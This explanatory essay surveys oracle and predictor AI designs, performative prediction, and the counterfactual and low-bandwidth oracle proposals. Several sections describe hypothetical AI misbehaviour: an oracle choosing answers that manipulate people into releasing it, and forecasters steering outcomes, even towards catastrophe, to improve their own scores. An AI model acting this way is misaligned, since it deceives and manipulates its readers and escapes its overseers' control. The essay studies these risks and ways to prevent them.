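# Why question-answering and predictive AI could be dangerous without being deployed as agents

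## What are oracles and predictors, and what does restricting agency mean?

An oracle AI is a proposed system that is allowed to affect the world only by answering questions. Researchers suggested it as a way to get the benefits of very capable AI without the dangers they expect from systems that act on their own, since people would decide what to do with the answers. A newer, related idea is to train predictors, which only estimate probabilities, in the hope that they never come to pursue goals. Both are forms of agency restriction, meaning any design, company policy or law that keeps capable AI from being trained or deployed as an agent. Critics argue that a restricted system could still contribute to a catastrophe, and they have described several quite different ways this might happen.

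### The terms, applied to one bank

An oracle is an AI system that can output only answers, such as figures or sentences. For example, officials in a finance ministry might ask a system whether a certain regional bank will fail before the end of the year, and it might return "12 per cent". The term describes what the system can output, not how engineers built it, how capable it is or whether it has aims of its own.

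A predictor is a system trained to give accurate probabilities or likely continuations, however it is later used. One kind estimates the probability of a statement such as "the bank fails before 31 December". Another kind, from which developers make today's chatbots, takes the opening of a text and produces what would probably come next. Given the first half of a newspaper story about the bank, it writes the second half. The likeliest ending of the story may be a collapse even if the bank is likely to survive, because newspapers seldom write at length about troubled banks that survive. Engineers can build an oracle from either kind of predictor by asking it questions and showing officials the answers. If they connect the same predictor to a trading account, it is no longer an oracle.

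An agent is a system that chooses its outputs because of the effects they will have, usually over many steps. One example is a program tasked with keeping the bank solvent that sells bonds, checks the balance sheet, writes to large depositors and checks again. But a system is an agent because of why it chooses its outputs, so it doesn't need a bank account or a robot arm. If the ministry's system returned 12 per cent because that figure, unlike 40, would keep depositors calm, it would be an agent even though it could only answer questions.

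Almost any model runs inside a scaffold, an ordinary program that sends it questions, passes on its results and may carry out its answers. The ministry's scaffold might gather the bank's filings each morning, send the model the question and e-mail the number to an official. Agentic deployment means running a model in a loop with tools, so that its outputs take effect without a person deciding each step. The scaffold would then prompt the model for the action that would most reduce the bank's chance of failure, perform it, send the model the new balance sheet and repeat. The model could be the same one that gave the 12 per cent figure. *AI Safety* (2026) gives an example of an intermediate arrangement, in which a scaffold proposes to install a software patch and a predictor can forecast the likely consequences before anything happens.

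Definitions of agency differ, and what a rule against agents would forbid depends on which one it uses. The older textbook definition counts anything that perceives its environment and acts on it as an agent, which, as *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) points out, includes thermostats. That paper prefers a spectrum, on which a system is more agentic the more complex its environment and goals are, the more freely it acts on a user's behalf, and the more its design relies on tools and planning. A more practical definition, one of several that *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) collects, requires a language model, a prompt that sets its general behaviour, and an "action space" of tools. *Computing with Agentic Oracles* (2026) requires only that an oracle have either autonomous goal-directed control or access to an environment. By that standard, a bank oracle that splits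 the question into parts, queries itself about each part and decides when to stop is already agentic, even though it outputs only a number.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) also treats agency as a matter of degree and divides it into three ingredients: intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, meaning the range of things a system can do to the world. Its example of intelligence with no affordances is a person with locked-in syndrome, who is fully conscious but unable to move. An oracle always has some affordances because people read what it writes, so the paper attributes some even to a system sealed inside an isolated computer.

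### Boxed oracles and tools

The standard early treatment of Oracle AI is *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012), which defines it as an AI that does not act in the world except by answering questions. The paper reviews methods for controlling such an AI and concludes that it "might be safer than unrestricted AI, but still remains potentially dangerous".

A shorter companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, states both halves of that verdict more firmly. People would still be vulnerable to traps, manipulation and dependence on the machine, yet oracles would be "strictly safer" than general AIs. One reason it gives is that people could agree on what a safe oracle is. Libertarians, communists, religious groups and environmentalists would each want different values in an AI that ran things on its own, and each would call the others' version unsafe,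 but all of them could agree that a safe oracle stays in its box and answers accurately. This is a good argument about the machine's own conduct, but it doesn't settle what the owners should do with the answers. The ministry, the bank's depositors and an investor betting on the bank's collapse may all want an accurate forecast and still disagree bitterly about publishing it.

Both papers were about a superintelligence that might have bad goals and that people had to contain. In the same year Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, objected to this picture in a long critique of the Singularity Institute, a research organisation devoted to the risks of advanced AI. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints the relevant part. His example was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he could but has no "utility", meaning a score for states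 of the world that it tries to maximise. It rates the possible routes and displays the result. Karnofsky called such a system a tool and distinguished it from the boxed oracle because a tool has no motives that need containing. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay that raises an economic objection to the proposal, traces the idea back to discussions in 2011 between Karnofsky and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.

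Nick Bostrom, one of the three Oxford authors, compares these possibilities in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group summary of the chapter, lists his four "castes" of powerful AI as oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools. The online encyclopedia Arbital describes a genie as pursuing a series of limited goals that its user sets. A sovereign acts on its own goals without waiting for orders. An oracle asked about the regional bank would estimate the bank's chances, while a genie told to arrange a merger would do so and then stop. A sovereign in charge of the financial system's stability might close the bank without being asked. A tool would be software that scored the bank's options and showed the scores.

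These castes overlap. Bostrom noted that an oracle could be a tool without anything like agency, or a rational agent constrained to act only through its answers. The officials could not tell which they had from the answer, since both return 12 per cent. Bostrom also thought that whoever could build a good oracle could probably build a generally capable AI, so the restriction would have to hold against people who already had the means to break it.

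### Scientist AI

The leading current proposal, Scientist AI, tries to guarantee that the oracle is the harmless kind. It is the project of Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner and a founder of modern deep learning, and LawZero, the non-profit he launched in Montréal in June 2025. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero started with $40 million from philanthropic backers. Bengio and colleagues described the plan, without equations, in a 2025 paper. The system would consist of a world model, which generates theories to explain data, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions. Both would carry an explicit measure of their own uncertainty. The paper proposes that scientists could use the system directly, developers could have it check the actions that AI agents propose, and researchers could use it to build even more capable AI with less danger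 than if they used agents.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026) later gave a more technical version, describing the system as a three-stage pipeline.

In the first stage, a program converts raw sources into statements and labels each one by type. If an analyst wrote in March that a regional bank was sound, the dataset records that this analyst said so, in this publication, on this date, rather than recording the bank's soundness as a fact. Only direct measurements, executed computations, proven results and open hypotheses appear as plain statements about the world. This is meant to keep the system from adopting the opinions and wishes of the people whose writing it learns from.

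In the second stage the developers train the predictor, *Q*. Given a context *x* and a statement *y*, it returns *Q*(*y* | *x*), an approximation of the probability that an ideal reasoner would assign to *y* after updating a prior *P*₀ on the dataset *D*ₙ. The target is therefore *P*ₙ(·) = *P*₀(· | *D*ₙ). Here *y* would be "the bank fails before 31 December" and *x* whatever the officials know about the bank. The predictor can answer at once, or it can first use a second component, the Explainer, to propose relevant hypotheses ("most of the deposits are uninsured"), then judge each one and average over them. The paper calls such a predictor honest if only the prior, the model class and the data determine its outputs. An honest predictor can be wrong for lack of data or computing power, but it cannot change an answer because of the effects the answer would have.

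Training is meant to ensure this by being consequence-invariant, which means that it never rewards a model for what happens after people release its predictions. For example, developers may train models on past bank failures, but they may not publish the models' forecasts in March and then favour the models that best predicted which banks had failed by June. That would count a forecast as a success even if it had caused the failure by starting a run on the bank.

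The third stage adds a scaffold and a guardrail. Before releasing an answer, the scaffold uses the predictor to estimate the probability of a specified harm if the answer is released and if the system abstains. It compares the two in log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and withholds the answer if the difference exceeds a threshold α. If, to use invented figures, the chance of a ruinous run on the bank is 20 per cent with the forecast and 5 per cent without it, the log-odds are about −1.39 and −2.94, a difference of roughly 1.56. The officials would then get the forecast if α were 2 but not if it were 1. Choosing α is a policy decision that better predictive accuracy cannot settle.

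Governments have begun to fund the project. In February 2026 a joint declaration by Canada and Germany identified LawZero's work as a possible area of cooperation (Government of Canada, *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance*, 2026). On 16 September LawZero (2026) announced joint funding of up to 300 million Canadian dollars for computing infrastructure in Canada, a larger research team and an office in Berlin. Mondaq's *Key Takeaways From All In 2026* (2026) gives the shares as up to 150 million Canadian dollars from Canada and up to 100 million euros from Germany. BetaKit reported that LawZero had "secured" the 300 million, but LawZero gave that sum as a maximum.

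In the same announcement, Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, said the system works purely from facts and does not pursue its own goals. The July paper makes a weaker claim, that under stated assumptions the training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. For the first stage of the pipeline, it lists requirements but does not give a finished algorithm.

### Where a restriction can act

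The 2012 work on oracles mostly assumed a finished superintelligence and focused on how to contain it. With Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues in 2026 want to intervene earlier, by training the system "within the box" so that it is unlikely to develop preferences at all. An agency restriction can thus apply to how developers train a system, what its outputs connect to, or who may use it.

A limit on training shapes the model itself, so it applies wherever the model is used. It is the only one of these limits that could stop the ministry's oracle from being an agent behind a screen, but it does not constrain the officials. A limit on connections restricts the scaffold, for example by withholding a trading account and outgoing e-mail and requiring a person to approve each step. It is easy to state and inspect, but a programmer with access to the model can remove it in an afternoon. A limit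 on use covers licences, security around the model and refusal of certain requests. The Scientist AI papers rely on limits of this last kind. The 2025 paper warns that someone could turn the non-agentic system into an agent by asking it what to do next and feeding back the results, and it looks to guardrails, security measures and law to prevent this. The 2026 paper places deliberate misuse outside the scope of its safety argument.

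The arguments that such systems could still be dangerous describe five routes to harm, and each gets around these limits at a different place.

- A forecast can cause the event that it forecasts, with no connection to anything except its readers.
- An answer can be a plan that does great damage once people carry it out, however honest the training that produced it.
- People can connect an oracle to tools and let it act, which removes the limit on connections and leaves the trained model as it was.
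- The accurate continuation of a text can be the one that a dangerous AI would write, in which case training for accuracy favours it.
- Goals can arise inside a system that its developers trained only to predict, so that careful and authorised users receive answers chosen for their effects.

The last of these assumes by definition that the system has goals. A successful version of Scientist AI would be a predictor without goals, so it would close off every route that requires them and leave the rest open. How much it would achieve therefore depends on whether the other four routes also require goals.

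## Can a forecast cause the event it forecasts?

People act on forecasts, and what they do can change whether a forecast comes true. A system that only publishes probabilities can therefore cause harm without any tools or goals of its own. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in his 1928 thesis that accurate economic forecasting was generally impossible, because a public prediction can defeat itself. Herbert Simon in one 1954 paper, and Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani in another, used fixed-point theorems from topology to prove that some forecasts influence the outcome and still match it, but they did not show how to find such forecasts.

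In 2020, the machine-learning paper *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues) gave the name "performative" to predictions that influence what they predict. In its example, a lender's model rates an applicant as risky, so the lender charges a higher interest rate, which makes the applicant more likely to default. That forecast is self-fulfilling, but others are self-negating. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes a navigation app that sends everyone leaving a concert down the fastest road, which then jams. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, gives a hospital example of each kind. A forecast that a discharged patient will soon return can prompt follow-up care that keeps the patient at home. A forecast that a patient will die can lead doctors to withdraw treatment that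 would have prevented the death.

### Stable and optimal predictors

Developers normally choose a model's parameters, written θ, to minimise its average error on data from a fixed source. Perdomo and colleagues drop the assumption that the source is fixed. They introduce a distribution map, *D*, a function that takes a model's parameters and returns the distribution of data that the world will produce once the model is in use. If a lender deploys model θ, then *D*(θ) describes the applicants and defaults that the lender will go on to see. The model's performative risk is its average error on those cases:

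PR(θ) = E[ℓ(*Z*; θ)], where *Z* comes from *D*(θ)

Here *Z* is one case, such as an applicant and whether they repaid, and ℓ measures the model's error on it. The parameters appear twice because they determine both the forecasts and the cases the lender uses to judge those forecasts.

A predictor can be good in two senses in this setting. It is stable if no other model would do better on the data that results from using it. In symbols, θ_PS minimises E[ℓ(*Z*; θ)] over all θ when *Z* is drawn from *D*(θ_PS). A lender with a stable model would find no reason in its new records to change the model. A predictor is optimal if it has the lowest performative risk, so that θ_PO minimises PR(θ). To know that a model is optimal, the lender would have to know what records every alternative model would have produced. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that this usually makes the optimum much harder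 to find.

Lenders usually respond to shifting data by repeatedly retraining and redeploying the model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that this process settles on a single stable point if ε < γ/β. Here ε limits how far the data can move when the parameters change by one unit, β limits how abruptly the slope of the error measure can change, and γ is the least amount by which the error measure curves upwards. For the squared error of one published probability, γ and β both equal 2, so the condition is that changing the forecast by one percentage point changes the true chance by less than one point.

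When the condition fails, retraining may never settle. In one of the paper's counterexamples, an event is certain if the forecast is below one half and impossible otherwise. No forecast is stable, so retraining alternates between forecasts of 1 and 0 forever.

### A bank with two accurate forecasts

Suppose a finance ministry publishes the probability of a run on a regional bank this year. If the figure is below 30 per cent, depositors stay calm and the chance of a run is 10 per cent. If it is 30 per cent or more, enough depositors withdraw their money to raise the chance to 99 per cent. The Brier score measures the accuracy of such a forecast as the squared difference between the forecast and the result, with a run counting as 1 and no run as 0, so lower scores are better.

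| Published forecast | Chance of a run once published | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.09 |
| 29% | 10% | 0.126 |
| 35% | 99% | 0.42 |
| 99% | 99% | 0.0099 |

Two of these forecasts are self-consistent, meaning that they are correct once their own effect is counted. They are also calibrated. About 99 of every hundred similar banks given a 99 per cent forecast would suffer runs, as would about ten of every hundred given a 10 per cent forecast. The ministry therefore can't choose between the two on honesty alone. If officials choose by accuracy, they will publish the 99 per cent forecast and probably cause a run, because that forecast's expected score is about nine times better.

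Retraining does not help either, because its result depends on the first forecast. If that forecast is 12 per cent, the next year's data indicate a 10 per cent chance, and the forecasts stay there. But if faulty data produce a first forecast of 35 per cent, depositors panic, the records show runs nearly everywhere, and the retrained model forecasts 99 per cent from then on. The convergence theorem does not apply here, because raising the forecast from 29 to 30 per cent raises the true chance by 89 points.

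A forecast that makes the run nearly certain scores well because nearly certain events are easier to forecast. A self-consistent forecast *p* has an expected Brier score of *p*(1 − *p*), which is worst at 50 per cent and falls to zero at either extreme. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, notes that expected scores improve as the outcome gets closer to certain under every strictly proper scoring rule, meaning any rule under which a forecaster without influence does best by reporting its true beliefs. These rules reward certainty whether or not there is a run. If the ministry could cut the chance of a run to 0.1 per cent by publishing that figure, the forecast would score better than the 99 per cent one.

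The forecast with the best score need not be self-consistent. Suppose that an event has a 70 per cent chance if the forecast is 50 per cent, and that the chance rises by a tenth of a point for every point added to the forecast. These figures fit a coin-tossing example by Perdomo and colleagues. The only self-consistent forecast is about 72.2 per cent, with an expected squared error of 0.2006. A forecast of 75 per cent has a lower expected error, 0.2000, although the event then happens only 72.5 per cent of the time. The exaggeration makes the forecast slightly less accurate, but it also pushes the event closer to certainty, which improves the score by more. The gain here is tiny, but according to *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023), such cases exist for every strictly proper scoring rule, and where outcomes respond smoothly to forecasts, the best-scoring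 forecast is almost never self-consistent.

### Influence that passes the tests

An auditor who saw only the forecasts and the results might never notice that the forecasts caused the results. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a learning method can always find predictions that shape outcomes and still pass strict tests of validity. The tests require multicalibration, meaning that forecasts match results on average overall, within each of many groups, and at each forecast level.

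The method publishes a forecast, observes what happens and adjusts, over many rounds. The final predictor picks at random among the rules used in those rounds. Its error on the tests shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√*n* after *n* rounds. The proof doesn't assume that people respond smoothly, so it covers thresholds like the depositors' 30 per cent. The kind of consequence-invariant training that Scientist AI uses would rule out this method, because the method learns from what happens after publication.

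The random choice matters when no single forecast is self-consistent. Suppose a government rescues the bank whenever the published chance of failure reaches 30 per cent. The true chance is 5 per cent with a rescue and 60 per cent without one, so any fixed forecast is wrong. But if the ministry chooses at random, publishing just under 30 per cent about 45 per cent of the time and exactly 30 per cent otherwise, banks fail about 30 per cent of the time on average. Tests that treat almost identical forecasts alike will find no error.

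A forecaster can pass the tests and still be uninformative. Perdomo constructs an event whose chance is one percentage point above the forecast when the forecast is 50 per cent or lower, and one point below it otherwise. A predictor that randomly chooses between 50 per cent and a slightly higher forecast passes every test that varies smoothly with the forecast, but its squared error is about 0.25, the worst possible in this case. Forecasting 0 or 100 per cent would give an error of 0.01.

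Perdomo concludes that a good predictor should steer outcomes as well as predict them accurately. This makes sense for a school that forecasts which pupils will drop out so that it can help them. In the bank example, a forecaster that steered for accuracy alone would publish 99 per cent. So a predictor that steers needs some measure of which outcomes are good, and people proposed oracles partly to avoid having to agree on such a measure.

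### Medical prediction models

Medicine offers the most concrete examples, because doctors already use predicted outcomes to decide whom to treat. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hospital that wants to give less palliative radiotherapy to patients with terminal cancer. It trains a model to predict six-month survival and reserves treatment for the patients with the best prospects. These patients tend to have slow-growing tumours, but fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws treatment from the patients whom it would have helped.

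The usual measure of such a model's performance, the AUC, then improves. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen survivor a higher chance of survival than a randomly chosen patient who died. In an invented example, half the patients have slow-growing tumours, half have fast-growing ones, and all used to get radiotherapy. Sixty per cent of the slow-tumour patients survived six months, against 40 per cent of the others, which gives an AUC of 0.60. If patients with fast-growing tumours no longer get radiotherapy and their survival falls to 20 per cent, the AUC rises to 0.71. The model would appear to have improved, although twenty more of every hundred patients with fast-growing tumours had died within six months.

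Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this can happen in a simple setting, with one yes-or-no patient characteristic and a hospital that previously treated everyone or no one. In their simulations, it did not require unusually strong treatment effects, and the AUC could rise by more than 0.1. Conversely, a model that saves high-risk patients by directing treatment to them can look worse afterwards, so a hospital might withdraw it even though it was working. They point out that the monitoring proposed by American and European drug regulators concentrates on predictive performance, which would miss both errors.

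They also prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, it either altered no treatment decisions or altered only those where treatment made no difference. In the bank example, if the chance of a run was 10 per cent before the ministry published anything, the 10 per cent forecast is calibrated both before and after publication. The 99 per cent forecast is calibrated only after publication, and comparing it with earlier records would reveal the mismatch. This check works for events with many earlier records, such as deaths from a common cancer, but is much weaker for rare events such as wars.

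This work relies on proof and simulation, with no patient data, so it shows that accurate models can harm patients, but not that any has. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* likewise uses a hypothetical scenario, in which a hospital denies ECMO, a form of life support, to anyone with a predicted survival chance below 10 per cent, including many stem-cell transplant patients. Their survival worsens without it, and the hospital never learns that better machines might have saved them.

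*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) cites a 2015 study by Rich Caruana and colleagues in which patients with asthma had a lower predicted risk from pneumonia than other patients. Their risk was lower because doctors had already been treating them more aggressively. The pattern in the records was real, but a hospital that used the prediction to treat these patients less would have put them in danger. To measure actual harm, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend trials that randomly give some caregivers access to a model and compare their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients.

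### What could choose the harmful forecast

None of the harm described so far requires the forecaster to have a goal. The hospital's model outputs what the records imply, and the ministry's 35 per cent forecast is a mistake. Steering, by contrast, means that a forecast gets published because its effects improve the forecaster's score. This requires something that selects among possible forecasts and responds to what they cause. Hudson lists four ways this could happen even if developers never intend it.

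One is search, in which a model might consider both 10 and 99 per cent, work out how each would score once published, and return the one with the better score. Developers could build this procedure deliberately, or it could develop inside the model during training, which would make the model an inner optimiser.

Selection between models can also favour forecasts that cause the events they forecast. A developer might train many forecasters and keep those with the best records, or customers might drop forecasters with poor ones. Suppose two firms each advise a hundred banks of the kind described above, and one always forecasts 10 per cent while the other always forecasts 99. The second firm will have a much better record, even if neither firm's model has goals or any understanding of depositors.

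Hudson's third possibility concerns generalisation from historical data. While a model trains on events that are already over, the truthful report always gets the best score. Once people read its forecasts, that may no longer hold, and the training data don't determine whether the model will then report the truth or whatever scores best. The last possibility is that developers might produce powerful models by some process other than gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model's parameters step by step to reduce its error. Hudson names no particular process, so this is more a reminder that the list may be incomplete than an argument.

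Experiments by Krueger and colleagues bear on the second possibility. They distinguish incentives that exist because influencing the data would improve performance from incentives that a training method reveals to the model, which then learns to exploit them. The researchers built very simple tests to tell the two apart. In one, a model predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so the best forecast for both is zero. But if its forecast for one exceeds 0.5, the other stops varying at the next step and becomes trivial to predict. A model that only reduces its current error should ignore this opportunity.

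Models trained by ordinary gradient descent ignored the chance to make later data easier to predict. The researchers then kept the same error measure but added population-based training, which runs many models side by side, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and varies their training settings. With this addition, models often learned to give a worse forecast now in return for easier data later. This happened more with larger populations and more frequent replacement.

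In a second test, a model plays a game against its own previous move. Defecting always gives a higher immediate reward, while cooperating raises the next reward. The researchers set the model to value only the immediate reward, yet population-based training often produced cooperation. Cooperation sometimes emerged even without selection between models. With Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, models kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three of five runs. The method had learned a correlation between the model's present move and its previous one. So a developer can't be sure that a training method leaves consequences out of account just because its stated objective does.

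The third experiment simulated a news service that recommends articles. Readers became more interested in whatever they saw, and those who disliked the recommendations used the service less. Recommenders that went through population-based training predicted clicks more accurately and changed both the readership and its interests faster. Usually only one type of reader remained after a few hundred steps. The simulation guaranteed some drift, so the finding is that selection increased it, though only among recommenders with accuracy above 60 per cent. Below that level, selection reduced the drift. Rotating models between copies of the environment, so that none benefited from its own influence, largely solved the problem in the two simple tests but did not work for the news service.

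Hudson ran a small simulation in which training does reward influence. A model predicted the results of eight possible actions, and a decision-maker used the predictions to choose one. Hudson let the training signal pass through that choice. The model became very accurate about the chosen actions because its predictions steered the decision-maker towards predictable ones. Its accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision-maker stopped benefiting from further training.

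Steering therefore doesn't always require a goal inside the model, because competition between models can select for steering without one. Under consequence-invariant training, developers would not be allowed to run such a competition, but customers could still create one by switching to whichever forecaster has the best record. Steering through learned search does require an inner optimiser, and steering through generalisation requires a model that pursues a better score in a way its training never tested.

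### From local harm to catastrophe

A ruined bank or a badly run radiotherapy ward is a local disaster. Whether a forecast could do far greater damage depends first on how many people rely on it. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* defines a self-fulfilling prediction as one that people find credible enough to use, in a system where the outcome depends on how they use it. Better AI forecasters would be more credible, and people would use them for more decisions. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* makes the same point about hospitals, where AI predictions may influence outcomes more pervasively as their use spreads.

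Relying on a single forecaster adds a separate danger. Suppose ten countries each have a fragile bank, and a forecaster has a 5 per cent chance each year of wrongly crossing the depositors' threshold. If every country uses its own forecaster and their errors are independent, the chance that all ten cross it in the same year is about one in ten trillion. If they share one forecaster, and its faults affect every country alike, the chance is one in twenty. The average number of false alarms is the same in both cases, one every two years, but the shared forecaster's false alarms all come at once, when no healthy neighbour is left to lend money. Separate forecasters would give less protection than this suggests if developers trained them on similar data, since their errors would then tend to coincide.

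How quickly the harm happens determines whether anyone can correct the mistake in time. A hospital might discover over several years that its model is harming patients, and change it. But depositors with phones can empty a bank within hours, before anyone retrains the forecaster or checks its data.

Forecasts of catastrophe often defeat themselves, since people who expect a flood build walls that reduce the damage, and this is a good reason to publish warnings. But the effect depends on what individuals gain by reacting. A depositor who expects a bank run may sensibly withdraw savings, which makes the run more likely. Similarly, if two rival governments both trust a forecast that war is likely, each may mobilise to protect itself and so confirm the other's fears. An honest forecaster without goals could start such a war by accident, especially if both governments used it, because they would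 be more likely to believe the forecast at the same time.

Steering could in principle lead to worse outcomes. In the worst case Hudson mentions, a forecaster that sought predictability would have a reason to prefer human extinction, because "a dead human is much more predictable than a live one". The experiments offer only weak support for this, because their models influenced simple simulated environments and were far from understanding enough to cause a catastrophe by publishing probabilities. But they suggest that the risk could grow with ability, since only the more accurate recommenders in the news simulation exploited their influence.

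## Can an oracle be designed not to steer people through its answers?

Sealing an oracle inside a secure computer doesn't stop it from steering the people who read its answers if it chooses those answers for the reward they will bring. Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the 2012 paper on boxed oracles, later looked for designs that would remove the incentive to steer.

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) start from a deliberately pessimistic model. The oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and maximises its reward, and at least one answer it could give would eventually lead people to release it. That answer might contain a bribe or a threat, or it might set off a chain of events that nobody traces back to it. Release brings the highest possible reward, so the oracle always gives such an answer. They chose this model because nobody knows how easily answers could manipulate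 people, and a design that is safe in the worst case should also be safe in milder ones. Always switching the oracle off before anyone reads its answer would remove the incentive to manipulate, but then nobody would learn anything from it, and it would have no incentive to be accurate.

### Drawing the incentive

A causal influence diagram is a way to find such incentives before building a system. It shows a decision, a reward and other relevant facts as points, with arrows from causes to effects. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) draw one for a question-answering system in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*. An arrow runs from the question to the answer, which is the system's decision. Another runs from the answer to the state of the world, because people read the answer and react. The question, answer and state of the world all have arrows to the reward,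 because together they determine whether the answer was correct.

The system has an "intervention incentive" on a point in the diagram if it could expect more reward by controlling that point as well as its own decision. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive only if a path of arrows still leads from the point to the reward after arrows carrying information useless to the decision are removed. The state of the world passes this test because an arrow runs directly from it to the reward. Passing means that an incentive is possible, and its strength depends on the actual probabilities.

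An incentive matters only if the system can act on it. A rain forecaster would score better if it controlled the clouds, but its forecasts don't affect the weather. A system that forecasts bank failures can affect the outcome, because depositors may withdraw their money in response to its answer.

The diagram applies only to a system that already selects its answers for their reward, which the hospital's survival model did not.

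### Hiding one answer in a hundred

Armstrong and O'Rourke's main proposal, the counterfactual oracle, is rewarded only for answers that nobody reads.

1. The ministry asks a question that events will settle, such as whether a certain bank will suffer a run this year.
2. The oracle gives its forecast to the scaffold, which makes a random draw that the oracle cannot predict.
3. In 99 draws out of 100, the scaffold shuts the oracle down with a reward of zero, and only then shows the forecast to officials.
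4. In the other draw, which Armstrong and O'Rourke call an erasure, nobody sees the forecast. A simple program stores it, waits for the result and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

In symbols, the reward is *I*_E · *S*(*F*, *o*), where *o* is the forecast, *F* is the result, *S* is a proper scoring rule, and *I*_E is 1 if the scaffold hides the forecast (event *E*) and 0 otherwise. The best forecast is therefore E(*F* | *E*), the expected result given that nobody reads the forecast.

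Suppose the ministry asks about 1,000 banks like the one in the earlier example, where the chance of a run is 10 per cent if the forecast is hidden and 99 per cent if a forecast of 30 per cent or more is published. The scaffold will hide about ten forecasts and publish about 990. The expected totals below assume that each scored forecast earns one point minus its squared error.

| How the ministry scores the oracle | Points for always forecasting 10% | Points for always forecasting 99% |
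|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 forecasts, after publication | 910 | 990 |
| Only the ten or so hidden forecasts | 9.1 | 1.2 |

An oracle scored on every published forecast gets its best score by forecasting a 99 per cent chance of a run, which causes runs at nearly all the banks. A counterfactual oracle, scored only on forecasts that depositors don't see, does best by forecasting 10 per cent, because a 99 per cent forecast would be badly wrong in those cases.

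In the influence diagram, showing a forecast removes the arrows into the reward, and hiding it removes the arrow from the answer to the world. Either way, the oracle has no path left to raise its reward by changing what happens.

The essay *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* explains the same idea in terms of ordinary machine learning. The hidden questions are training examples, drawn at random from the questions people actually ask. The essay quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who argues that if the model can't predict which questions will be drawn, there can be no noticeable difference between the questions it trains on and those it answers for readers. This guarantee doesn't hold for a model trained only on old records.

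The drawback is that the ministry must decide what to do about ten banks a year without a forecast, and the oracle learns from only those ten results. Hiding 10 per cent of the forecasts would give the oracle ten times as many results to learn from, but also increase the ministry's decisions without a forecast tenfold.

### What an unread forecast describes

The counterfactual oracle forecasts what would happen if nobody read its answer, so its answers can be wrong once people read them. Armstrong and O'Rourke showed this with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the forecast, the companies earned between 0 and 25. If investors saw it, a company earned 70 per cent of what it would have earned otherwise, plus 60 per cent of the forecast. The network learned to forecast the unread profits almost perfectly, but its error on published forecasts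 never disappeared. For a company that would have earned 6 on its own, it would forecast 6, and publishing that would raise the profit to 7.8. A published forecast for that company would be correct only if it were 10.5.

Such an error could be disastrous for the bank. Suppose rumours have raised the chance of a run to 35 per cent if no forecast is published. The counterfactual oracle has no incentive to give any other figure, but publishing 35 per cent makes depositors panic and raises the chance to 99 per cent. The ministry would have to keep the figure secret and use it only to decide whether to help the bank.

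In other cases, the useful forecast is of what would happen if nobody read it. A town deciding whether to issue a flood warning wants to know what will happen without one. But such a forecast may not answer the question officials have in mind, because they might act without reading it. If the government might rescue a failing bank on its own analysts' advice, the forecast includes the chance of that rescue, so it doesn't give the chance that the bank will fail without a rescue.

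The questions must also have outcomes that will be observed even when nobody sees the oracle's answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if doctors test the treatment after the oracle's answer is erased. Otherwise the program has no result to score the answer against, and the oracle learns nothing about such questions.

Officials also have to avoid asking again when a forecast is hidden. Suppose they resubmit the question and publish the new answer. If the oracle tends to give the same answer each time, a hidden forecast of 99 per cent is scored after depositors have read 99 per cent, and it gets a nearly perfect score. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, expect people to ask again in practice, perhaps rephrasing the question, because they want answers to all their questions.

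Using several oracles causes the same problem even if nobody breaks the rules. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each ask a counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle forecasts as if nobody will see its own answer, but takes into account that people will see the other's. Suppose two such oracles forecast the bank run, and 1 per cent of each one's answers are hidden independently. When one forecast is hidden, the other is public 99 per cent of the time. If the public forecast is 99 per cent, the best hidden forecast is also 99 per cent. The two oracles can therefore settle on the forecast that causes the run, just as an ordinary oracle might. Using the same random draw for both would prevent this, but rival companies would have to agree to share it.

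One way to keep an oracle from steering people through its answers would be to train it to forecast a world in which nobody can build oracles. Rubi and Johannes note that nobody knows how to do this, because developers can't occasionally create such a world to check the answers. That world would also differ so much from the real one that the forecasts might be of little use.

### A short list of answers

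Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, lets people read every answer but restricts what the answers can be. The oracle must choose from a list that people have checked in advance, in the simplest case "yes" and "no", so it can't write a persuasive letter asking to be released. If people can't check every possible answer, the designers could estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter ones.

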